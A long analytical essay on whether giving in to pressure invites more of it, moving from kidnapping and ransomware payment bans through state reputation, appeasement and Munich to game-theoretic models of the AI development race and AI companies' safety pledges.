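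The freeze also gives families a reason not to call the police. Jenkins warns that outlawing payment may lead people to negotiate in secret. If more families settle privately, recorded kidnappings will fall even though kidnappers are just as active. The Italian studies rely on official and press records, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the sentence for kidnapping, because killing the hostage then added less to the punishment. Deaths became less common when Italy later raised the sentence for murdering a hostage.

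### Ransomware

A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage, and risks arrest when he collects the money. A ransomware criminal can attack many organisations from another country, and leaving their files locked costs him almost nothing. Far more victims therefore have to refuse to pay before he is deterred. In the earlier formula, if carrying out the threat costs nothing, an attack is profitable when the share of victims who pay exceeds c/D, the cost of the attack divided by the ransom. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $400,000 (both invented figures), attacks are profitable when more than one victim in forty pays.

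Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, has reported that about 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 and about 25 per cent at the end of 2024. Its clients may not be typical, but if they were, 25 per cent would still be ten times the payment rate that the attackers in this example need. Ransoms might fall as more victims refuse, but attacks would still be worthwhile if ransoms dropped to a quarter of their original size.

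There is less evidence on whether attackers return to the same victim. In surveys by Cybereason, a company that sells protection against such attacks, about four fifths of the organisations that had paid a ransom said they were attacked again. That figure means little without the rate for organisations that refused. Poor security could explain both why an organisation had to pay and why criminals got in a second time. To show that a payment brings the attacker back, a study would have to compare payers with refusers whose defences were equally good.

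Some governments have begun to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying, and North Carolina also forbade them to communicate with the attackers. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other organisations would have to notify the government before paying.

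The effect of such a ban depends on whether attackers choose their victims. Suppose public bodies make up a tenth of all victims, and a quarter of victims of every kind would otherwise pay. If attackers don't distinguish between victims, a ban that everyone obeys lowers the overall payment rate only from 25 to 22.5 per cent. The attacks continue, and public bodies lose the option of buying back their files. If attackers do check who can pay, they have a reason to leave public bodies alone, but they may attack private firms instead, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

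An evaluation of a ban on ransom payments would therefore have to track attacks on private firms as well as public bodies, and compare them with attacks in similar places that have no ban. It would also need a reliable count of payments, which would be hard to get because organisations that pay illegally have reason to hide it.

Without a ban, victims' interests still conflict, because one company's refusal barely changes the overall payment rate. Even if nearly all victims began refusing, attacks could take years to become unprofitable, and the organisations attacked in the meantime would lose their files.

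## Whether states that back down are challenged more

When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, President Truman argued that failing to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Leaders still defend wars this way, and early theorists of deterrence such as Schelling gave them good reasons to. But political scientists who searched government archives in the 1990s and 2000s mostly failed to find evidence that backing down invites new challenges. Several concluded that leaders were fighting to protect reputations that their enemies ignored.

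The dispute is about a state's reputation for resolve, meaning how willing others think it is to risk war to get what it wants. A state may damage this reputation by conceding to a demand or by dropping a threat of its own. Researchers often call both backing down, although only the first is a concession.

### What leaders look at in a crisis

In a 1996 book, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer examined two crises over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina in the years before the First World War. He drew on a finding in social psychology that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to someone's character and conduct they welcome to the circumstances. On his theory, a government welcomes a rival's retreat, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances and doesn't expect another. If the rival stands firm, the government concludes that it is dealing with a resolute state. The theory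 therefore implies that a state can earn a reputation among its enemies for firmness but not for weakness.

Mercer found that leaders in these crises, and in those before and during the Korean War, worried about their own reputations. He said in 2013 that these worries were often mistaken (quoted in Appel, 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*).

Press, in *What causes credibility* (2001), tested a simpler theory, that leaders believe a threat if the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Between 1958 and 1962, the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats over Berlin and Cuba and then backed down. If its record had counted against it, American and British officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press read their papers and found that they took Soviet threats more seriously over the period, as his theory predicted.

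The Soviet case is evidence about bluffing, since the Soviet Union was abandoning its own threats. Press's study of the 1930s, *The Credibility of Power* (2004), bears more directly on concessions, because Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Germany. Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. He found no sign that these leaders relied on the Allies' record of keeping or breaking commitments.

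In his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, Press observes that leaders take care to keep their own commitments because they expect opponents to be watching, yet pay no attention to whether their opponents keep theirs (quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*). If that is right, a state that concedes loses little beyond what it gives up. It would also help explain why Iran's long record of refusal hasn't discouraged its opponents.

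### Crises that never happen

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) argued in *Revisiting Reputation* that the sceptics had looked for reputation's effects where they were hardest to see. One problem is that a state's record affects what others believe about its interests. A government that watches a rival give up one island may decide that the rival cares little about islands. Years later, its ministers may say only that the rival has no interest in fighting for the next one. A researcher would count that as evidence that the ministers judged the rival by its interests and not its reputation, although their view of those interests came from the earlier retreat.

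The other problem is selection. Suppose twenty governments consider challenging a state with a record of standing firm. Fifteen drop the idea because of that record, and five go ahead because they think it doesn't apply to their dispute. A historian who studies the five resulting crises will find that none of the challengers took the record seriously, and may conclude that reputation doesn't matter, even though it prevented fifteen other crises. Even in the crises that do occur, leaders mostly discuss what is new, such as troop movements, because they considered the opponent's past before the crisis began.

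Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits this account. Before the invasion, Argentina's foreign minister reasoned that Britain had chosen to negotiate rather than fight over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. After it began, Argentine representatives said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight. *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”* (Marquez, 2014) reports Press saying that a country's credibility depends on power and interests "at least during crises", which is compatible with this account.

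Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore studied how often challenges begin. They used a standard dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to war. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. A country that yielded in a dispute without using force received a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year. The score then fell by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after a decade.

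| Comparison | How much likelier a new challenge is |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than 2.5 times |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country has recently been in | More than 2 times |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 1.6 times |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times |
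| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 1.5 times |

The second and third rows suggest that the state that won the concession learns most from it, but onlookers learn too. Mercer's theory, in which firmness earns a reputation, is consistent with the last row but not with the others. Yielding in disputes over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on challenges over territory. This counts against the strongest version of Schelling's view, in which a retreat anywhere invites challenges everywhere. Replacing the leader who had backed down did not restore a country's reputation, although *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* cites later research in which reputations belong to leaders as well as to states.

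Some of these differences may have other causes. A country may yield because a revolution has weakened it, and its neighbours may then challenge it for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for military and economic capabilities, and the effect remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. Neither step fully accounts for sudden weakness that doesn't show up in the statistics. The figure of fifteen is especially open to doubt, because a country that gives up part of a disputed province often still holds the rest. Selection can also make the estimates too low. If governments back down mainly when they expect little damage to their reputation, the concessions in the data will look safer than the ones they avoided.

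Even if the whole effect is due to reputation, it may not justify a war. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of a new challenge each year (an invented figure). Suppose also that conceding doubles that chance for a year, after which the extra risk falls by a tenth of its starting value each year. Over ten years, one concession leads on average to about 0.28 extra challenges. Fighting to avoid them is worthwhile only if the loss from each challenge would be more than about three and a half times the extra loss from fighting now instead of conceding. If the yearly chance were 20 per cent, the concession would lead to 1.1 extra challenges, and the state would have much more reason to fight.

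One of the writers whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo criticised replied in War on the Rocks that a state's record probably does influence potential adversaries, but still denied that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how much a state's reputation from one dispute affects others. *Fighting for Credibility*, a study of American conflicts from the Gulf War to Syria, argues that the sceptics have neglected how adversaries learn about a state's power and interests.

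### Concessions to separatists

A government with many ethnic groups should be especially reluctant to give in to the first that demands self-rule, if it expects the others to follow. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested this on separatist movements active between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments made fewer concessions when the country had more ethnic groups and when the land those groups might later claim was more valuable. In a later book, she interpreted Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to its other minorities.

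In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) questioned Walter's data on self-determination movements. They identified 464 movements in 120 countries, while her main analysis covered 86 in 51 countries and overrepresented violent ones. They also thought she had missed many concessions. For example, she recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris, although India gave both their own states. Of the 51 cases in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Sambanis and colleagues.

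Part of the gap arises because they define concessions more broadly, counting modest decentralisation in Brittany and promises of autonomy that a government has only partly kept. But when they put their coding into her analysis and changed nothing else, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a statistically significant effect. A stricter version of their coding gave the same result. The change affected at most 35 of her 86 cases, so her finding was fragile.

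This still leaves open whether concessions are safe, since governments might be wrong to concede so readily, just as they might be wrong to fight. Researchers have to test this by looking at what other groups do after seeing one group succeed. Walter found that they were more likely to take up arms. Forsberg found no such effect in a 2013 study of the years after the Cold War.

Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and distinguished autonomy granted after a group had fought from autonomy granted without fighting. Other groups were more likely to rebel only after a concession that followed fighting, and only if they had no autonomy of their own and no share in the central government. Such a group's chance of starting a territorial civil war rose by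 more than 2.5 percentage points in the year after the concession, and the increase had almost disappeared ten years later.

India shows how this might work. In the 1950s, Nehru's government conceded only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then demanded states of their own, but without forming armed movements. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her rivals, and armed movements spread across the northeast. In 1989, a leader of the Bodo rebels said that the central government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

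In this account, other groups learn which methods the government rewards as well as how firm it is. A concession to a peaceful movement may therefore bring more demands without more wars, and Bormann and Savun measured only wars. The difference they found between the two kinds of concession is also less certain than their main result. The estimate for concessions made without fighting is so imprecise that the difference passes only the more lenient of the usual statistical tests.

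### Conceding to one challenger to resist another

The studies so far treat a concession as a possible sign of weakness. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, pointed out that fighting may also weaken a state. He defines appeasement as conceding without getting anything in return, in the hope of avoiding or delaying a conflict. He showed that a state with limited resources may deter a second challenger better by conceding to the first.

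His model changes Kreps and Wilson's reputation model by letting the first fight use up strength needed for the second. Two challengers in turn either accept a state's demand, worth *t* to the state, or defy it. If the state fights a challenger, each side loses *k*. A strong state still collects *t* by fighting, but a weak one collects nothing. After one fight, even a strong state can collect only *t*/*a* from the second, where *a* is greater than 1. The challengers know only the probability *p* that the state is strong.

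Suppose that *t* is 15, *k* is 10, *a* is 2 and *p* is 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy Treisman's conditions. The table gives the results for a strong state that the first challenger has already defied.

| Strong state's response to the first challenger | Gain from the first | Gain from the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Fights | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fights, if fighting didn't weaken it | 5 | 15 | 20 |

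If the state concedes, it keeps its full strength. The second challenger would then lose 25 by defying a strong state and nothing by defying a weak one, an average loss of 18.75, so it prefers to accept the demand and lose 15. If the state fights the first challenger, it would have to give up 10 to gain only 7.5 from the second, who knows this and can safely defy it. A weak state also does better by conceding, so the second challenger cannot infer from a concession which kind of state it faces.

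This outcome is possible only when

*k* ≤ *t* ≤ the smaller of 2*ak* and *kp*/(1 − *p*).

Below the lower limit, even a state at full strength would lose by fighting, so it couldn't deter anyone. If *t* exceeds 2*ak*, a strong state would rather fight both challengers. If it exceeds *kp*/(1 − *p*), the second challenger would rather risk a challenge. In the example, the limits are 10 and 30. The state must also begin with a good reputation, because a value of *t* above *k* can satisfy the condition only if *p* is greater than a half. Treisman's argument therefore hardly applies to a state that others already think is weak.

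A weak state can protect itself by always fighting the first challenger only if *t* lies between *ak* and *akp*/(*a* − *p*). With the figures above, the lower limit is 20 and the upper limit is 12, so no demand meets this condition. If a fight reduced what the state could collect next by only a sixth, with *a* at 1.2, fighting could deter when *t* was between 12 and 20, and conceding could work when it was between 10 and 24. Between 12 and 20, where either could work, the right choice depends on how the second challenger would interpret a concession.

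Treisman illustrates the model with Britain's concessions to the United States between 1895 and 1902 over a canal in Central America, the border of Alaska, and Venezuela's border with British Guiana. Britain was worried about France and Russia, and the Boer War eventually tied up 300,000 of its troops. France did not take the retreat over Venezuela as a sign of weakness. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down.

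Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, put its reputation ahead of its finances. The president of its Council of Finance wrote in 1625 that "the lack of money is serious, but it is more important to preserve reputation". Spain's intervention in a succession dispute in Mantua drew money away from its forces in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628.

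Treisman does not present these cases as a test of his model. Britain's experience is also less reassuring about the United States itself, which made two more demands after winning the first. Treisman cites the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that one British concession had led to harsher American demands, but the sequence of demands would look the same if it had. The case is better evidence that onlookers can understand why a state is conceding than that the state receiving the concession will be satisfied.

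### Munich

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied Prague six months later and invaded Poland in September 1939. Critics of appeasement cite Hitler's 1939 remark, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich", to explain why he went on to take more territory.

The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* counters this with Press's finding that Hitler and his generals reasoned largely from the military balance. The two are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Hitler had to judge how much Britain and France cared about eastern Europe as well as how many divisions they had. Munich was evidence of how much they cared. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's objection applies here, since discussions of the military balance in 1939 can't show where his view of Allied interests came from. A contemptuous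 remark also doesn't show that he would have left Poland alone if the Allies had stood firm over the Sudetenland.

Defenders of Britain's appeasement policy usually argue that the government had little choice. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* interprets the policy as a way to gain time for rearmament, rather than the traditional view of it as a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler. Treisman emphasises the number of Britain's enemies. In December 1937, British military chiefs warned that they could not foresee being able to defend the country's interests against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Treisman also describes a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a declining state is unsure how much its opponent wants. Conceding gives the state a chance to find out, but leaves it in a worse position if the opponent wants everything.

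The delay helped Britain only if it gained more strength than Germany did. Germany also used the year to rearm, and the Sudetenland contained the fortifications that Czechoslovakia's defence depended on. Treisman's model leaves out this disadvantage of conceding, because the first challenger makes only one move and cannot use what it has won to demand more. He accepts that conceding is never rational when the challenger means to destroy the state in a single round. When a challenger makes limited demands one at a time, he thinks conceding may help the state survive longer, even if everyone knows that the challenger will want more.

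Limited resources also don't explain why Britain conceded to Germany in particular. In 1934, Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, proposed cutting imperial defence to pay for an air force that could deter Hitler. He was even willing to stop defending the naval base at Singapore, and so to take more risk with Japan than with Germany. The cabinet rejected the plan, and in 1938 Chamberlain, by then prime minister, conceded to Hitler at Munich.

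## What yielding means in a race

At Munich, it was clear what giving in meant because Germany had made a demand. In a race, the pressure may come only from a competitor's pace, without any demand. People still worry that "rolling over" to this pressure encourages more of it, but giving way can mean two opposite things. If its rivals won't slow down, a company that would rather develop AI slowly may join the race or drop out.

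*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes an actor's opponents more likely to race too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while others carry on may lose years of progress and its lead without making anyone safer. To judge either claim, we need to know how rivals respond to racing or pausing.

### How rivals reply

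Economists call two sides' choices strategic complements if, when one side does more, the other's best reply is to do more too, and strategic substitutes if its best reply is to do less. Suppose two AI developers each choose a speed, and each one's best speed is 6 + 0.5 × the other's speed. Both settle at 12, since 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. If one commits to 8, the other's best speed falls to 10. A developer might slow down when its rival does if it cuts corners mainly to keep up.

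Now suppose each side's best speed is 18 minus half the other's speed. Both again settle at 12, but if one commits to 8, the other speeds up to 14. This could happen if a rival's slowing down makes the prize easier to win and so more worth pursuing.

The same rules show what happens when one side yields. Suppose your rival becomes keener and would now go 3 faster than before at any speed you choose. You can stay at 12 or adjust to your new best reply. Each cell gives your speed and then your rival's.

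| | At the start | You commit to 8 | Rival becomes keener, you stay at 12 | Rival becomes keener, you adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 12, 12 | 8, 10 | 12, 15 | 14, 16 |
| Substitutes | 12, 12 | 8, 14 | 12, 15 | 10, 16 |

In the last column you yield to the pressure, speeding up if the speeds are complements and slowing down if they are substitutes. Either way, your rival ends up going 1 faster than if you had stayed at 12. The worry about rolling over can therefore be justified for joining the race or for dropping out, but not for both in this example, because where speeding up spurs the rival on, slowing down restrains it.

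The effect on safety also depends on what makes the race dangerous. With substitutes, your commitment to 8 cuts the combined speed from 24 to 22 but raises the faster developer's speed from 12 to 14. This probably makes the world a little safer if each developer's haste adds its own risk, but it makes the world more dangerous if the danger depends only on whoever goes fastest.

### How far a race resembles extortion

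A blackmailer makes a threat because he hopes the victim will pay. A developer that speeds up usually wants to get somewhere first, and would prefer its rivals not to speed up in reply. If you refuse to join on the principle that you never reward pressure, you don't deny it anything it wanted, and its pace doesn't depend on your policy.

Joining may still encourage the race, as it does with complements, but through an ordinary causal effect, because the rival sees you speed up and responds. A developer that judges each act by its consequences would already count this effect.

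The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates the difference. Each side rushes because it fears coming second and would rather have some chance of controlling the outcome than be certain to be helpless. Each side's rushing makes the other go faster, though neither is trying to do this.

The argument against paying blackmailers also applies in a race when someone pressures you because they would gain if you yielded. A rival that may gain if you drop out has a reason to announce an enormous data centre if it expects the announcement to make you quit, much as Selten's chain store has a reason to fight an early entrant. A developer known not to quit under such pressure removes that reason. Pressure can also come from people who may gain if you join the race. A chip supplier, or an official with a budget to defend, might exaggerate a foreign rival's progress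 because they expect this to persuade a government to speed up. They would have less reason to do so if the government were known to check such claims first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who favour joining often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to go slowly but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. They tend to doubt that an agreement could change this. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed fanciful to him.

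Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave a counterexample in a 2026 essay on restraint in AI development. In it, your country and a rival could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. You think the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you would create and the one your rival would.

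If your rival will rush, you have a strong argument for rushing too, because being first means less risk and a future you prefer. But if your rival will hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and being first may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side wants to do what the other does. This resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The outcome is stable if both sides go slowly or if both rush.

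Whether the example is a stag hunt depends on how much you would dislike a world led by your rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and a surviving world that you lead is worth 1. The table assumes that the slow world is worth the average of your world and your rival's, and that if you both rush, you are equally likely to finish first.

| | If a world led by your rival is worth 0.5 | If it is worth 0 |
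|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only your rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The middle column is a stag hunt, and going slowly is your better choice if you think your rival is more than 46 per cent likely to do the same. The last column is a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a world led by your rival is worth less than about a ninth as much to you as one you lead. So people who agree about every extinction risk in the example can still disagree about racing, because some of them think a rival's victory is almost as bad as extinction.

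Carlsmith adds that going slowly can be the only equilibrium if a second project creates extra danger. Suppose both sides rush, both systems get built, and each can fail disastrously independently of the other. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. With the values in the middle column, rushing alongside your rival is worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 you get by letting it rush alone.

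Carlsmith draws this analysis largely from a 2022 discussion by the researcher Katja Grace. In a traditional arms race, each side has a reason to build more weapons whatever the other does. Following Grace, he argues that AI may be different, because what you build may destroy you along with everyone else. If so, pessimism about a rival can be self-fulfilling. In the middle column, a government will rush if it thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to hold back, but not if it thinks the chance is 50 per cent.

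He doesn't claim that the real race favours slowing down. Some participants may not believe that AI could escape human control. They would rush whatever the others did, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

### What slowing down alone achieves in the models

Economists have built several models of the AI race in which rivals can respond to one developer's restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In their abstract, the economists claim only that such commitments can help "in some environments".

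In the same model, firms also have a reason to join the race. Once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect with a model of three identical labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk that all three share. Gan sets the model up so that racing labs devote half their computing power to this research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast.

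| | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab cuts its share to 5% | 44% | 65% |
| One lab cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| A rule holds all three to 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab that almost stops therefore achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Most of this comes from the danger it no longer creates. If its rivals kept racing at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61 per cent, so the rivals' slowing down accounts for about 4 points of the 18-point fall.

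By Gan's formulas, this cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 per cent, and its expected payoff by about a fifth. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rival is more likely both to survive and to win. So rivals would have a motive to push a cautious lab out of the race if they thought it would leave.

Gan's rivals do not always slow down in response to restraint. When one lab eases off, each of the others becomes likelier to win, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. That is a reason to slow down. But an extra month's lead also improves a lab's odds most when its chance of winning is close to a half. In a race between three or more, each remaining lab moves closer to that point, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes from an equal start, the rivals slow down only if

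prize / value a surviving lab keeps without the prize > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of labs. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times what a surviving lab keeps anyway, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. Gan's example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a little restraint has no effect on rivals, and only a large cut slows them. Speeds can thus be complements in a contest between two countries and substitutes among five companies, even if the technology is the same.

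Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, is less encouraging about restraint. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player with stricter restrictions than the loosest player's gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens them to match. All the players end up at the same level, and which levels are stable depends only on the preferences of the most reckless player, the one who values winning most.

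In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)).

Here π is how much the most reckless player values winning, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and α is how decisive a technical advantage is. If π is 0.1, two players accept a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe when α is 3. When α is 30, they accept a 42 per cent chance, even though neither values winning at more than a tenth of what it would lose.

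Even where the most reckless player sets the risk, a cautious player could lower it by committing first, because how reckless a player chooses to be can depend on how close its rivals are. Polborn's players choose at the same time, so none of them can influence the others this way. But suppose that one of two players could first bind itself to half the usual level of looseness. With α at 3, the other's best reply is to tighten its restrictions too, because it can stay ahead with less looseness, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7 to about 4.9 per cent. The cautious player's own chance of winning falls from a half to about a quarter.

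### Acting as you would want everyone in your position to act

A developer could also drop out for a reason that doesn't depend on how rivals respond. One possible motive Carlsmith lists is to follow the policy you hope everyone in your position would follow, even if you don't expect them to. The case for this is strongest when developers use the same excuse. If each builds dangerous AI because the others would build it anyway, each helps give the others that excuse, and all of them might be better off if everyone who reasoned this way stopped building it.

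The prisoner's dilemma in the last column of the earlier table shows how often the two sides' choices must match for this argument to hold. Suppose that you and your rival reason so similarly that your choices match with probability r. Going slowly is then worth 0.45r to you and rushing is worth 0.25r + 0.5(1 − r), so going slowly is better if r is above about 71 per cent. Someone who follows functional decision theory could take such a match into account even if neither side can see or influence the other, as long as it comes from their shared way of deciding.

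Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, replies that some developers' professed beliefs and intentions suggest they would keep racing whatever anyone else did. Your choice would then neither influence theirs nor correlate with it, so you can't count them among the people your policy covers. He allows that some decision theories might imply that you should follow the policy such racers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this less natural. He made this argument when he was about to join Anthropic, to explain why he did not think the company should shut down unilaterally, though he thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race.

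His reply succeeds against a single rival of this kind. In both columns of the table, rushing is better than going slowly if your rival is certain to rush, unless a second project adds as much danger as in the 20 per cent case. With several rivals, the answer depends on how their risks combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers, including you, each add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that staying in the race is worth as much to you as avoiding 15 points. If you stop alone, you give up the equivalent of 15 points to avoid 10. If one other developer reasons as you do and would therefore stop too, you avoid 20 points, and stopping is the better policy even though the other three continue.

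But if the danger depends only on the most reckless developer, as in Polborn's model, one racer who never adjusts is enough to keep the danger at the same level. Carlsmith's reply therefore shows that you can't assume every racer reasons as you do. To show that you should keep racing, he would also need to show that too few others reason as you do, or that those who don't would cause the catastrophe anyway.

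We also can't be sure which developers would really charge ahead. A developer that hopes its rivals will give up benefits from seeming unstoppable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out his steering wheel, so what it says is weak evidence of what it would do.

The argument for stopping has its own difficulty in deciding who is in "your position". If only developers who take the danger seriously stop, they will leave the race to people who take it less seriously. A conditional policy avoids this by having a developer slow down as long as enough others do, while keeping the ability to speed up if they don't.

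Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that a policy like this can work between two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. Each keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks away. When racing is a believable punishment, this arrangement is stable if, and only if, both firms do better by keeping to the safe pace than by both racing. Here a known readiness to join a race helps prevent one. (If the risk is so high that racing would no longer be the best reply to a racer, the punishment stops being believable, but another equilibrium in which the firms keep to the safe pace still exists.)

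Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, a longer delay allowed a firm that cheated to build a bigger lead before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay made restraint impossible to sustain.

### Whether stopping alone tightens the race

If the leader stops while others continue, its lead shrinks, and critics of unilateral pauses argue that a closer race is more dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes dropping out from what he calls burning a lead, where a developer that is six months ahead can spend those six months on safety without falling behind. After that, it must speed up again or let someone else overtake it.

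How long a lead lasts depends on how fast rivals improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Progress might also slow if the leader stopped contributing to it, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Carlsmith thinks the lost ground could matter a great deal if the rival is an authoritarian state, and that advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this.

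An example from Fudenberg and Koh shows why a leader might decide against slowing down. The leader is level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival would catch up and then also keep to the safe pace, slowing down makes both of them permanently safe. If the rival would keep racing, slowing down uses up the lead for only a short period of safety. The leader's expected profit is then 0.3396 per unit of its current profit rate if it slows down, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away.

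The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, and neither figure includes the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. A firm that gave even slight weight to that harm might choose to slow down. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The objection to stopping alone is therefore weakest when racing is most dangerous, provided the firms recognise the danger.

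It's also unclear that a narrower gap makes everyone more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A leader's pause leaves its followers less far behind and gives them a safe move to respond to, so on this evidence it might make them more careful. But once they overtake it, the former leader is more tempted to take risks. The experiment used a simplified game, and companies backed by investors and governments may react differently.

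The objection doesn't apply to a developer that is already well behind, since it has no lead to lose. If it drops out, fewer competitors remain, and whether that lowers the risk depends on the model. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of its fixed resources into speed, so fewer firms means less risk. In Polborn's earlier model, a player who leaves a three-way race raises the chance of catastrophe, from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent in the example with α at 3, because a small advantage is more likely to decide a contest between two players.

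## How AI developers' pledges have held up under competition

In the race models, the effect of one developer's restraint depends partly on what its rivals expect it to do next. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises about how they would act if their own safeguards fell behind or a competitor drew ahead. Rivals could plan around these promises only if they believed them, but each company was free to rewrite its own.

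### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI later cited this clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

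The clause gave rivals a reason to be careful, because it promised nothing to reckless ones. OpenAI would therefore have dropped out without rewarding anyone for putting pressure on it. But OpenAI would have decided which projects were careful enough, and a rival couldn't know its decision in advance. Competitors may find it hard to agree on which projects qualify. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't know whether Anthropic was developing AI safely (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

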